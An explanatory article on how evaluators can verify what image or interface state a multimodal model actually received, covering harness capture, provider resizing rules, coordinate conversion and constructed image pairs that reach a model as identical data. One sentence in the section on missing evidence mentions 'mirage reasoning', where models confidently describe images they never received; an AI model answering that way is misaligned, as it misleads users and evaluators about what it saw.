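# Verifying what image or interface state a multimodal model actually received

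## How a picture or a screen reaches the model

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts images as well as text. To test one, an evaluator shows it a picture or a computer screen, asks a question or sets a task, and compares the result with the evaluator's view, which is the original picture, the live screen or a recording of the screen. The model receives only the data left after several programs have copied, shrunk and repackaged that picture or screen. Verifying the model's input means finding out what that data was.

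Suppose an evaluator has a web form with a small ticked checkbox open on a 4K monitor (3840 by 2160 pixels). The evaluator asks the model whether the box is ticked, the model answers no, and the evaluator records a perception error. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) notes that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on such a screen is about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 screenshot. At that scale, a tick's two-pixel stroke would be less than one pixel thick. The recorded error may be correct, but the evaluator has not checked whether the model received a screenshot, whether it was captured before or after the box was ticked, or whether anyone shrank it.

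The assumption that a model sees what its user sees is a poor premise for grading, though it is easy to make. Anthropic's documentation for its coding product, for example, tells users in a passage on debugging layouts that "Claude sees what you see," which is good enough as a description of a convenient tool.

### From the source to the model's context

The harness, the software that runs an evaluation or an agent, sits between the screen and the model. It captures the screen, builds the request to the model and carries out the clicks and keystrokes that the model returns. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* explains that Claude has no direct connection to the computer it operates; the developer's application takes the screenshots and passes them on. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer use* describe the same loop for their models. When the model runs on a provider's servers, each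 party can normally inspect only part of the route from screen to model.

| Stage | Evaluator | Harness developer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: picture file or running program | Sees it on screen | Sees it, and can query the program | Has no access |
| Capture | Needs a saved copy | Has the captured image | Has no access |
| Encoding by the harness | Needs a saved copy | Has the bytes before and after | Has no access |
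| Request | Needs a log | Has what the harness sent | Has what arrived |
| Provider's resizing and conversion | Has no access | Can sometimes calculate the new size | Has the processed image |
| Division into visual tokens | Has no access | Can count tokens at most | Has the tokens |
| Language model's context | Has no access | Knows which messages went in | Has the full context |

The agent's view and the evaluator's can differ at the source, because the agent often works on a virtual display inside a container while the evaluator opens the same form on a monitor of a different size. Both need information about the interface state, some of which never appears on any screen. The interface state is the condition of the program at one moment: the values in its fields, the open dialogs, the scroll position, and the control that will receive the next keystroke.

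A screenshot records one region of the screen at one moment. On some systems the operating system draws a page's drop-down menus, so a capture of the browser's viewport (the visible part of the page) omits a menu that the evaluator can see. Anthropic warns that a model appears to fail a task when it cannot see the menu it needs. The notes to *computer use preview*, a demonstration agent for Google's Gemini models, list the same fault as a known issue. An application may also take a moment to redraw after a click, so Anthropic suggests waiting for it to finish; its sample code waits half a second. If the capture fails, the harness should return an error message instead of an image.

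Next the harness encodes the capture. It may shrink the image, save it as PNG or JPEG (a format that discards fine detail to save space), and convert the file into text that fits inside a request. The result is the sent image, the exact image bytes that leave the harness. A simple mistake can make the harness send the wrong image. For example, the sample code in Anthropic's documentation uses a one-pixel placeholder instead of a real screenshot, with a comment explaining that a real program captures the screen. A developer who forgot to replace the placeholder would send the model that pixel instead of the screen.

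The request combines the image with the instructions and the session history. Each screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so harnesses remove old ones as they accumulate. Anthropic calls keeping the last three and pruning every 25 turns a reasonable default, but for several of its newest models it advises against pruning in the harness and recommends clearing old results on the server. An evaluator reviewing a recording may therefore see a screenshot that is no longer in the model's context. With server-side clearing, even the harness's copy of the request will contain images missing from that context. In OpenAI's loop, the harness can continue a session by sending the previous response's identifier, so the latest request may omit earlier screenshots that the model may still have.

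The provider then prepares the image for the model. For Claude, this includes shrinking images that exceed the size limits, padding the right and bottom edges, converting the format and correcting the orientation, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. By default, the API shrinks ordinary images without returning an error, but it rejects oversized screenshots returned to Anthropic's newer computer and browser tools. A developer can calculate the processed image's dimensions from the published rules, but the response doesn't include the processed image itself.

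The model's software divides the processed image into visual tokens, the units the model uses to handle pictures. For Claude, one token covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1280 by 720 screenshot becomes 1,196 tokens. The evaluator's five-pixel checkbox fills less than 4 percent of one patch, and the rest contains the background and perhaps the start of the label.

*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) defines the visual interface as everything derived from the image that enters the language model's context and that the model can use. Reasoning cannot restore information lost before this point. The definition assumes that the model has no other access to the raw picture, such as a second branch that reads it at high resolution. It also treats the input as fixed at one moment. If the agent uses a zoom tool, a new image goes through the whole process and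 the visual interface changes.

Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machine holds all three roles in the table and can examine the processed image directly. The items in the last three rows are inaccessible mainly to people who test commercial models from outside.

### Screenshot, page code and accessibility tree

A photograph reaches a model as an image. A program's interface can reach it as a screenshot of the rendered screen, page code, an accessibility tree, or a combination of these. Page code usually means all or part of the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured record of the elements on a page. The accessibility tree is a text description of the controls, made for screen readers and other assistive software. It gives each control a role such as "checkbox", a name and a state.

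The form the model gets depends on the harness. OpenAI describes a built-in loop that runs on screenshots and a set-up in which the model writes short scripts and can work through the DOM. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude can request the accessibility tree, the page's plain text or a screenshot. The documentation recommends reading the tree first because it often uses fewer tokens. Two agents built on the same model can therefore do the same task on the same page from quite different inputs, and one may finish without receiving an image.

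A screenshot shows only what is inside the viewport, and it leaves out hidden state. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, points out that a field can display a new value before the program has saved it. A screenshot would show the evaluator's tick if the box was in view and the image kept enough pixels, but it could not establish that the subscription had gone through.

Page code can be wrong about the tick, whatever the image's resolution. In HTML, the "checked" attribute records whether a box is ticked when the page loads. MDN's *&lt;input type="checkbox"&gt;*, from the standard reference for web developers, warns that the attribute does not change when the user clicks. The click changes only a property of the live element, which scripts can read. A harness that copies the page's HTML into the request would therefore show the evaluator's ticked box as empty. Page code can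 also omit text that appears inside images. AI Engineer recounts a demonstration with a deceptive button in which an advertisement's sponsorship label appeared in the screenshots but not in the DOM information, because the label was part of an image.

The accessibility tree should carry the current state of a standard checkbox. But many sites build their own checkboxes from general-purpose elements, and MDN's *ARIA* notes that the site's script must then update the state that assistive software reads. If the script redraws the box without updating that state, the person sees a tick while the tree still records "false". Developers can also remove an element from the tree on purpose, and W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* includes a heading that an attribute removes. Anthropic lists content that often has no useful entry in the tree, including interfaces drawn on a canvas,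 embedded video, long lists that load a few rows at a time, and frames from another site. The default reading of the tree covers only visible elements, goes 15 levels deep, and should stop at 50,000 characters with a note saying so.

### Four ways the two views differ

Evidence is missing when it is not in the model's input. For example, the relevant box may have been below the edge of the viewport, the capture may have failed, or the harness may have already pruned the only screenshot that showed the evidence. A fluent answer does not prove that the model received an image, because models sometimes describe and reason about images they never received, a behavior known as mirage reasoning.

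Evidence is altered when a program shrinks, compresses or converts the image before it reaches the model. The typical case is a checkbox shrunk until its tick is unreadable. Alteration is a matter of degree, and the same reduction can leave a headline readable, so an evaluator has to check the particular detail rather than the image as a whole.

An input that was accurate when captured goes out of date when the interface changes. In an example from AI Engineer, a harness correctly converts a point in a screenshot to position (340, 200) on the page, but the layout then shifts and the control moves down by 80 pixels, so a click at that position misses it. Text can go out of date too. The labels that Anthropic's browser tool uses to refer to elements stay valid until the tab navigates or the page changes materially. Anthropic's servers cannot detect a stale label, so the harness has to.

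When the evaluator looked at a picture but the model got text, comparing resolutions is pointless. The evaluator has to read the text and check whether it includes the fact in question and states it correctly.

A wrong answer can have more than one of these causes. If a screenshot is too small to show the tick and was also taken before the tick appeared, sending a larger copy of it won't help.

### Evidence that never arrived and evidence that went unused

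The evaluator originally complained that the model had missed a tick. The model may have had the evidence and failed to use it, or it may never have had the evidence. Cakiroglu and colleagues observe that an outsider can't tell from the model's output which one happened. They cite an audit by Wu and colleagues (2026) that attributed 86.9 percent of a strong model's errors in visual mathematics to perception. The audit used a second model as judge, which had no way to verify what visual information had reached the first.

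If the tick was missing from the input, the wrong answer is not evidence about the model's ability to recognize ticks, and the item does not belong in a perception score. It can stay in a test of the whole product, where losing the tick is a real defect, but the fault then lies with the harness or the provider's processing. If the tick arrived in readable form and the model ignored it, the error counts against the model.

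The remedy for a doubtful answer should depend on whether the relevant detail reached the model. Cakiroglu and colleagues compare four things a system can do with such an answer: accept it, tell the model to look again at the relevant region, let it reason for longer, or encode the image again from a higher-resolution crop. Only re-encoding changes the visual input the model receives, so it is the only option that can supply a missing detail, but it is unnecessary when the detail was there from the start. A wrong diagnosis can also spread through training, because a reward model (a model that scores another model's work during training) learns to miss what the judge that labeled its examples missed.

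It is hard to establish that evidence was strictly absent from what the model received. Cakiroglu and colleagues show that if two images produce even slightly different data at the visual interface, some possible checker could tell them apart, so finding that the data are "very similar" never proves that the evidence was lost. To prove loss, they use certified pairs, which are specially built images that have different correct answers but reach the model as identical data. A checkbox shrunk to five pixels would probably still be a little darker with a tick than without, so some trace of the evidence would arrive, and the model may or may not be able to read it. Such cases are better recorded as "received in degraded form" than as simply received or absent. The obvious next step is to send an enlarged crop and ask again, but a crop both adds pixels and points the model to the right place,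 so a corrected answer does not by itself show which of the two the model had needed.

Comparing digests can remove some of the uncertainty. A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint computed from data, and two pieces of data with the same digest are, for practical purposes, identical. If the digest of the saved capture matches that of the sent image, the harness changed nothing in between. A mismatch is less informative, because saving the same pixels in a different file format also changes the digest. Cakiroglu and colleagues can run the image processor themselves, so they compute digests over everything it outputs, including the array's contents, its shape and the accompanying metadata. With a commercial model, an evaluator can compute digests only for data up to and including the request.

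## What providers say they do to an image

An outsider's main evidence about the image a commercial provider has processed is what the provider publishes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish rules for image input, but only Anthropic's and OpenAI's are detailed enough to give the dimensions of the processed image. The companies don't date these pages, so the rules below are as they appeared in Anthropic's *Vision* on 24 November 2026, in OpenAI's guide to image input on 20 October, and in Google's *Media resolution* on 30 October.

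### Patches, limits and padding

Every visual token takes up space in the model's context and costs money, so providers cap the number that one image can use. For Claude, an image uses ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Anthropic limits both the length of an image's longer side and the number of tokens it uses. The limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens on the standard tier, and 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens on the high-resolution tier, which covers Claude 4.7 and later models. An image within both limits keeps its size. Anthropic's servers shrink any other image to the largest size that keeps its proportions and meets both limits.

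The token limit usually determines the final image size. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot scaled to the standard tier's edge limit would measure 1568 by 882, but that is over the token limit because it needs 56 columns and 32 rows of patches, or 1,792 tokens. The largest size that fits is 1456 by 819, which needs 52 columns and 30 rows, or 1,560 tokens. One more pixel of width would add a 53rd column and exceed the token limit.

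An image with both sides under the edge limit can still be shrunk if it would use too many tokens. Anthropic gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels, which would use 2,145 tokens and is resized to 924 by 1307. The company says overlooking this resizing is the most common cause of misaligned coordinates.

Padding then extends each side to the next multiple of 28 pixels. The 1456 by 819 screenshot gains 21 blank rows at the bottom and nothing at the side. Padding removes no content and leaves the top-left corner in place, so it matters only if someone divides by the wrong height.

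The rule sets the new dimensions but not the algorithm that blends old pixels into new ones. Anthropic reported in its May 2026 guidance that several common resizing algorithms gave identical results in its tests of click accuracy. Finding a button requires less detail than reading a two-pixel tick, so these tests don't show whether the choice of algorithm affects very fine detail.

OpenAI's newer models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the developer chooses how much shrinking to allow through a setting called "detail". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists these values:

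- "low" fits the image inside a square of 512 by 512 pixels.
- "high" allows up to 2,500 patches.
- "original" keeps the image's dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels.
- "auto", which also applies when the developer leaves the setting out, behaves like "original".

If the image still needs more than 30,000 patches after these rules, the API rejects it. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 by 6000 image on GPT-5.6, which needs 35,344 patches at "original" and is rejected, but is shrunk to 2,500 patches at "high" and accepted. The calculator also displays the resized dimensions, so an evaluator doesn't have to work them out.

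The same setting can behave differently on neighboring models. On GPT-5.5, "auto" behaves like "original", but on GPT-5.4 it behaves like "high", which allows up to 2,500 patches and no side longer than 2,048 pixels. An evaluator who compares the two models on large screenshots without specifying the setting is giving them different images, which may explain part of any difference in score. GPT-5.4's "low" setting is odd because it allows more patches (6,144) than "high". A 2048 by 2048 image keeps its full size at "low" but shrinks to 1600 by 1600 at "high".

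For some older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, OpenAI's API processes images differently at the "high" and "auto" detail settings. It fits the image inside a 2,048-pixel square, reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels if it is still longer than that, and charges for each 512-pixel tile needed to cover the result.

Google publishes token budgets for images but not pixel sizes. For its Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, a still image gets roughly 280 tokens at the "low" setting, 560 at "medium", 1,120 at "high" and 2,240 at "ultra_high". The default is 1,120. Google recommends "ultra_high" for computer use, so an agent harness that keeps the default gives the model half the recommended budget for each screenshot.

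Without a patch size, nobody outside Google can turn these budgets into the dimensions of the processed image. In *Media Resolution*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer asked what pixel resolutions "low" and "high" correspond to, because without them it was impossible to tell whether a larger source frame would help or just be shrunk again. Google's *Vision understanding* states that for Gemma 4, a model with public weights, the token budget determines how much the software resizes the image. Gemma 4's budgets include 280, 560 and 1,120, the same numbers as for Gemini. This suggests that Gemini uses a similar mechanism but doesn't confirm it.

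### The checkbox at each setting

If the harness sends the 3840 by 2160 screenshot from the earlier example at full size as an ordinary image, Claude's standard tier shrinks it to 1456 by 819 pixels. At that scale (1456 / 3840, or 0.379), the 16-pixel checkbox is 6.1 pixels wide and the tick's two-pixel stroke is about three-quarters of a pixel thick. The high-resolution tier shrinks the screenshot to 2576 by 1449, which reaches both limits exactly. The checkbox is then 10.7 pixels wide and the stroke is 1.3 pixels thick.

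The OpenAI result takes one more step. At "original", GPT-6 Astra receives the screenshot at full size, in 120 columns and 68 rows, or 8,160 patches. At "high" the budget is 2,500. OpenAI's *Images and vision*, the June 2026 edition of the same guide, prints the formula for the first estimate of the scale:

√(32² × 2,500 / (3840 × 2160)) = 0.556

That would make the image 2133 by 1200 pixels, but covering it would take 67 columns and 38 rows, or 2,546 patches, which is slightly over budget. The scale therefore drops to 0.548 so that the height is exactly 37 patches. The processed image is 2104 by 1184 pixels, needs 2,442 patches and shows the checkbox 8.8 pixels wide. The current edition describes this adjustment in words, with the same result.

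| Model and setting | Processed image | Tokens or patches | Checkbox width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" or "auto" | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 | 16 px |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2576 × 1449 | 4,784 | 10.7 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2104 × 1184 | 2,442 | 8.8 px |
| GPT-5.4, "auto" | 2048 × 1152 | 2,304 | 8.5 px |
| Claude, standard tier | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 | 6.1 px |
| GPT-4.1, "high" or "auto" | 1365 × 768 | 6 tiles | 5.7 px |
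| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 288 | 144 | 2.1 px |
| Gemini 4, default | Not published | About 1,120 | Unknown |
| Gemini 4, "ultra_high" | Not published | About 2,240 | Unknown |

These are patch counts, which OpenAI converts to billed tokens by multiplying by a factor that depends on the model. The factor is 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI bills the full-size screenshot as 9,792 tokens.

For Gemini, an evaluator can at least calculate how much of the screen each token covers. At the default budget, a token covers on average a region of the original screenshot about 86 pixels square. That falls to 61 pixels at Gemini's "ultra_high" setting, compared with 74 on Claude's standard tier, 42 on its high-resolution tier and 32 for GPT-6 Astra at "original". One model's tokens may carry more detail than another's, so an evaluator can't tell from these coverage figures whether a particular tick is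 preserved.

The resolution of the agent's display can matter as much as the provider's limits. If the harness runs its virtual display at 1920 by 1080 and the program still draws the checkbox 16 pixels wide, Claude's standard tier again reduces the screenshot to 1456 by 819, but the checkbox is now 12.1 pixels wide instead of the 6.1 it gets from a 4K display. A 4K display fits more onto the screen, but on that tier each item gets fewer pixels. Sending a screenshot smaller than the limit also loses detail. The 1280 by 720 screenshots behind the earlier five-pixel figure, which Anthropic recommended in May as a safe default for its 4.6 models, use only about 80 percent of the pixels the standard tier allows.

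### Where a click lands

Shrinking also affects actions, because Claude returns positions in the pixels of the processed image. If the provider shrinks the image, the harness needs the processed image's dimensions to convert each position back to the screen.

Suppose the harness sends a 1920 by 1080 screenshot as an ordinary image to a standard-tier model, which returns x = 1000 for a button. The processed image is 1,456 pixels wide, so the button is 1000 × 1920 / 1456, or about 1,319 pixels, from the left edge of the screen. A developer who looked only at the edge limit and assumed a width of 1,568 would get about 1,224. The click would land 94 pixels too far left and could miss an ordinary-sized button, even though the model had located it correctly.

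Each click falls short of its target by one-fourteenth of the target's distance from the left edge, and by the same fraction of its distance from the top. Clicks near the top-left corner may therefore still work, while those near the right edge miss by as much as 137 pixels. A model that perceives small controls poorly would not produce such a regular pattern, so plotting the misses against screen position can help distinguish a conversion error from a perception error.

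Dividing by the padded height produces a smaller error of the same kind. In this example the padded image is 840 pixels high and the content is 819, so a click meant for the bottom of the screen lands 27 pixels too high. Horizontal positions are unaffected because the width, 1,456 pixels, is already a multiple of 28.

High-density displays (HiDPI or Retina) add another conversion. The operating system places windows and clicks in logical coordinates, but draws each logical unit with several physical pixels. Anthropic notes that macOS screenshots often have twice the resolution of the screen coordinates in each direction. At that ratio, a screen of 1920 by 1080 logical units produces a 3840 by 2160 capture. If Claude's high-resolution tier processes that capture and the model returns x = 1000, the position is about 1,491 in the capture and 745 in logical coordinates. A harness that doesn't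 divide by two will click twice as far from the left edge as it should.

High density helps legibility, however. A checkbox 16 logical units wide is 32 physical pixels wide on that screen, and it reaches the model 21.5 pixels wide on the high-resolution tier and 12.1 on the standard tier. The evaluator needs both the display's scale factor and the screenshot's dimensions to predict what the model received.

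### Animations, metadata, documents and video

Anthropic accepts GIF files but uses only the first frame of an animation, so if someone sent a recording of a form being filled in, the model would receive a picture of the empty form. OpenAI supports only non-animated GIFs.

Anthropic states that Claude receives no image metadata, and OpenAI states that its models do not process original file names or metadata. A model asked when a photograph was taken therefore has no access to the time the camera stored in the file, although the evaluator's picture viewer may display it. A correct answer must come from the visible scene, the accompanying text or a guess.

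Cameras often store a photograph sideways, with an instruction in the metadata to rotate it. Anthropic's servers correct the orientation, so the model should receive the picture upright. But a script that reads the stored width and height without applying the rotation will convert coordinates with the two values swapped.

Anthropic says its servers convert the pages of a PDF sent as a document into images at dimensions the developer does not control, so the method for recovering coordinates does not apply to them. An evaluator who needs to know a page's resolution has to convert the page to an image before sending it. Google's budget for a PDF includes the document's native text at the "low", "medium" and "high" settings. If Gemini reads a small footnote correctly, it may have used the text stored in the file rather than the image of the page.

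For video, the provider also selects which frames reach the model. According to Google's *Video understanding*, as it stood on 2 October 2026, Gemini's default "static" mode takes one frame per second, and developers can set another rate. At the default rate, the model gets one of every 30 frames in a screen recording made at 30 frames per second. A confirmation message shown for 0.4 seconds has about a 40 percent chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

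Each frame is also encoded coarsely. At 70 tokens per frame, the default in Google's table, each token covers on average a region about 344 pixels square in a 4K recording. The "high" setting allows 280 tokens per frame, which reduces the region to about 172 pixels square. An evaluator who watched the recording at its full frame rate and resolution has therefore seen much that the model could not use.

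Several Gemini Flash models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model requests parts of the video as it works and can choose frames, audio or a transcript at varying rates. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) presents this mode as a cheaper and more accurate way to handle long recordings. Because the model chooses what to load, two runs on the same file may receive different evidence. The response lists each request and its result as separate steps, which confirms that the model loaded something. However, the steps in Google's sample response contain only identifiers and signatures, not the times of the frames.

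A developer who manages the conversation history in this mode has to send all of those steps back with the next question. Leaving them out loses the video context, and Google warns that the API does not currently return an error when this happens.

### From silent shrinking to an error message

In 2026, Anthropic changed its description of what happens to oversized screenshots. In guidance dated 13 May, it told developers that full-HD and larger screenshots sent to the Claude 4.6 models "will be silently downscaled", and called this the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolution. By November, Anthropic had documented the current rule that the API rejects such screenshots when they are returned through the computer and browser tools. Developers can now also request an error for other oversized images.

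When the server shrank oversized images, the harness's log held a higher-resolution copy than the model received. Under the rejection rule, those tools accept only images within the limits, so the logged copy has the same dimensions as the image the model received, apart from padding. To interpret an older result, an evaluator needs to know when the harness ran and which version of the tools it used.

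The two sets of rules also give different sizes. In May, Anthropic expressed the standard limit as 1.15 megapixels instead of a number of tokens. Its sample code reduces a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1429 by 804, while the November rule allows 1456 by 819. Either size is safe for a developer who shrinks the image before sending it. Someone using the May formula to reconstruct the server's resizing would be wrong by about 25 screen pixels at x = 1000 in the resized image.

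### Published rules and the running system

A provider's rules apply to the image as it arrives in the request. They don't cover earlier changes made by a browser, chat app or harness, and some apps compress uploads. If an app had already reduced the 4K screenshot to 1280 by 720, Claude's high-resolution tier would leave it at that size. An evaluator who calculated from the original file would predict a 10.7-pixel checkbox, but the model would have received a 5.3-pixel one.

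Anthropic and OpenAI both accept a web address in place of the image data and fetch the file themselves. If the website has replaced the file since the evaluator opened it, or serves different versions to different visitors, the calculation may be correct for a picture the model never received.

The published rule may also not match the software that handled the request. OpenAI's guide gave different limits for GPT-5.2 in June and October. The June edition allowed 1,536 patches at "high", which makes the 4K screenshot about 1649 by 928 pixels and the checkbox 6.9 pixels wide. The October edition allows 6,144 patches and a longest side of 2,048 pixels, which makes the checkbox 8.5 pixels wide. Either OpenAI changed its processing or it corrected the page, and we can't tell which from the two editions alone. The difference is small in pixels, but a result from the summer could be based on either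 size.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about how many tokens each video frame gets. For the "medium" setting, Google's table lists 70, while its video guide lists 258 for every setting except "low". A developer who needs the model to read a barely legible detail can't tell from the documentation which budget applies.

A developer also reported a mismatch in *Image token counts in GPT-4.1 don't match docs*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The developer sent GPT-4.1 a 1024 by 1024 pixel image, and the API reported 772 tokens, while the documentation's example gave 1,024. OpenAI's current guide lists GPT-4.1 among the models whose image tokens are calculated from tiles. That method gives 765 tokens for the image, which leaves seven for a short text prompt, so the developer's measurement was probably right and the example was probably wrong for that model.

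Two posts on Google's forum about older Gemini models report token counts that don't match the published rules, one too high and one too low. *Incorrect Image Token Calculation Results in Overcharging* describes a small image that used 1,032 tokens where the documentation gave 258. The author quotes a rule that charges 258 tokens for each 768-pixel tile of a larger image, so a 3840 by 2160 picture should take 15 tiles and 3,870 tokens. In *Gemini_api_image_url file size and token count is not match*, another developer counted 258 tokens for a picture of that size. These are individual reports, and a wrong count may reflect faulty billing instead of faulty image processing. But if the second count did reflect the processing, that developer's model worked from a far coarser picture than the published rule implied.

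## Proof that different pictures can arrive as the same data

Two different images can become identical after processing, and the size of the result doesn't tell an evaluator whether that could have happened. For example, if a program halves the width of a grayscale image by averaging each pair of neighboring pixels, the pair (100, 100) becomes 100, and so does (120, 80). The first original is plain gray and the second has a light stripe beside a dark one, but someone who receives only the shrunken image can't tell which original it came from.

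The documentation for Pillow, a widely used Python imaging library, describes this equal weighting as the "box" filter. Other filters blend more pixels with unequal weights, which makes the differences that vanish less obvious. When Pillow's bilinear filter halves an image, it computes each new pixel from four old ones in the proportions 1, 3, 3, 1. The rows (100, 100, 100, 100) and (120, 40, 160, 80) both give 100, the second because (120 + 3 × 40 + 3 × 160 + 80) / 8 = 100.

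The change must also cancel in the neighboring new pixels, which use some of the same four columns. The two rows differ by (20, −60, 60, −20), or 20 times (1, −3, 3, −1). The next new pixel starts two columns further right, so the last two differences get weights 1 and 3 and add up to 60 − 3 × 20 = 0. The differences cancel in the same way in the new pixel to the left.

### The null space of a resize

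Cakiroglu and colleagues turned this cancellation into a general method called AliasForge. It relies on how resizing software stores its weights. Many programs use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents a fraction as a whole number of very small units. A copy of Pillow's resize code hosted by Gemfury reserves 22 bits for the fraction, so it stores a weight of 1/8 as 524,288 units of 1/4,194,304 each. Pixel values are also whole numbers, so the resize only multiplies and adds integers until the final rounding.

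A calculation of this kind is a linear map, represented by a matrix K, so any two images x₀ and x₁ satisfy K(x₁) − K(x₀) = K(x₁ − x₀). If K turns the difference between the images into zero, both give the same result. The differences that K turns into zero make up its null space. Shrinking an image produces fewer numbers than it takes in, so the null space always contains some nonzero differences. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that, for every fixed-point downscaler, some of these consist of whole numbers. Two 8-bit images can differ by one of these only if it changes no pixel value by more than 255, because the values run from 0 to 255.

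Pillow shrinks an image horizontally and then vertically. Docs.rs' *mlxrs 0.1.0*, which documents an independent reimplementation that matches Pillow's output byte for byte, describes the image between the two passes as 8-bit. A difference that cancels in the horizontal pass therefore never reaches the vertical one, so AliasForge needs to search in only one direction.

To make a pair, the researchers start with an image 896 pixels square, which a bicubic filter will halve to 448. The pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) cancels under that filter as well. They multiply it by 20, repeat it across the width of the image, and add it to selected rows to produce visible bands of fine vertical stripes. One image gets two bands and the other gets three. The model receives the same data for both, although a reasoning step that counts two bands is right only for the first. The same technique can draw a 3 in one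 image and an 8 in the other.

### What follows from equal data

The proof concerns a verifier, a model that judges whether a reasoning step is correct for a given image. Let s(x) be the state of image x after some processing stage, z the visual interface, Q the question, R the reasoning step, and ω the randomness used in sampling an answer. If s(x₀) = s(x₁), and no later stage reads the image by another route, then (z, Q, R, ω) has the same probability distribution for both images. The verifier's output depends only on these four variables, so its distribution is also the same for both images.

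Suppose the step is correct for x₀ and incorrect for x₁, and the verifier accepts it with probabilities p₀ and p₁. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two images, is ½(p₀ + 1 − p₁). If the verifier receives the same input for both images, p₀ equals p₁ and its balanced accuracy is exactly ½. A verifier that always accepts is right on one image and wrong on the other, and one that flips a coin has the same expected score. The score measured from a finite number of sampled answers can still be slightly above or below ½ by chance.

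Nothing the model does with the same data can raise that expected score, whether it reasons for longer, follows an instruction to look again, takes a vote among many critiques or views a second copy of the same image. An action can help only if it gives the two images different states or brings in new information about them. If a fraction κ of the pairs in a test are certified, no verifier can score above 1 − κ/2, which is 95 percent when 10 percent of the pairs are certified.

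The proof is short, and Cakiroglu and colleagues present the theorem as a limiting case of a standard result in information theory. The theorem is useful in practice because an evaluator can check its main condition, that the states are equal, by comparing digests, without querying the model or having its weights.

A verifier could still tell two images apart if their values of z are only nearly equal. The best balanced accuracy any verifier could achieve is ½(1 + TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two images' distributions of z are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A deterministic processor gives each image a single fixed value of z, so TV is 0 if the two values match and 1 if even one number differs. The best possible accuracy is therefore 50 percent if the values match and 100 percent if they differ.

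A model's score isn't enough to determine whether two pictures arrived as the same data or the model failed to tell them apart. In one set of controls, the striped images were not shrunk, so the stripes that distinguished them were still in the data. Balanced accuracy was still between 0.4975 and 0.5028, about what a pair certified to arrive as identical data would produce.

### Certifying the pairs

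The image processor for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, returns five fields: the pixel values, the dimensions of the patch grid, the text tokens and two arrays that describe the tokens. The researchers certified a pair of images only if their digests, computed over all five fields, matched. They also altered one element in each field and confirmed that the digest changed. That test can't detect a field missing from the list, so the certificate still depends on the list being complete.

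They predicted from the resize alone whether the construction would work on each model before they built any pairs.

| Model | Resize | Pairs certified | Difference in the model's decision scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Halved | 15 of 15 | Zero on all 8 measured |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Halved | 10 of 10 | Zero on all 10 |
| VisualPRM-8B | Nine tiles halved, plus a thumbnail at one-sixth | 20 of 20 | Not available |

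VisualPRM-8B was the hardest target because the pattern had to vanish from both the tiles and the thumbnail. It required changes of up to 140 gray levels instead of 60. The researchers couldn't compare decision scores for this model because it returned invalid numbers on all the hardware they tried, but the certificate doesn't depend on those scores.

None of the 147 controls was certified as producing identical data. Forty-five used patterns in the same places and at the same strength but outside the null space, and 30 used images that the processor did not shrink. The other 72 used patterns calculated with ordinary decimals and then rounded to whole pixel values, which left about 1 percent of the 602,112 output values per image different, or roughly 6,000. Accepting 99 percent agreement as proof that evidence was lost would have been wrong in all 72 cases.

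The researchers also certified 24 of 24 pairs on four more image processors, this time without running the models behind them.

### Which resizes allow it

AliasForge can examine a resize before anyone draws a picture. It either finds a pattern that fits within the pixel range, proves that none exists within the family it searches, or leaves the case open. Cakiroglu and colleagues applied it to 20 bicubic configurations from released models and got a definite answer for each. Seventeen allowed certified pairs, and all of these shrank the image by a whole-number factor (2, 3, 4 or 6). The other three, two with a factor of 1.5 and one with 2.5, had no such pattern within the searched family. Four of the 20 configurations, including both at 1.5, used image sizes that differ from the processor's default, so their results don't describe the models as they normally run.

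The whole-number pattern applies to bicubic filters, not to resizing in general. Bilinear and box filters also allow the construction at a ratio of 3.01, where bicubic doesn't. Lanczos, a sharper filter, prevents it at ratios of 2 and 3 but allows it at 6 and 8. None of the tested filters prevented it at every ratio, so changing the filter isn't a reliable defense.

At a resizing ratio of 1.5, a pattern that cancels exactly under a bicubic, bilinear or Lanczos filter would have to change a pixel by more than five billion gray levels, which rules it out. But Cakiroglu and colleagues note that the final rounding can still make two different images identical, depending on the picture the pattern is added to.

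Bilinear downscaling by a factor of 1.5 can turn different pictures into the same data. Each new pixel blends three old ones in the proportions 1, 5, 3 or 3, 5, 1, and with exact weights the pattern (−1, 5, −8, 5, −1) cancels. Pillow can't store a ninth exactly, so its rounded weights leave a remainder of less than a millionth of a gray level. On a plain gray background, rounding to whole gray levels removes that remainder, so the images with and without the pattern come out identical. "Not constructible" therefore doesn't mean that every pair of different images stays different.

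### Deciding when to look again

The researchers built a router to help systems use computation where it could improve the result. For each answer, the router chose among the four responses compared earlier, from accepting the answer to re-encoding the image. It used a score calculated from the processed image alone. A small decoder estimated the probability that the reasoning step was correct, and an estimate near one half suggested that the evidence might be missing.

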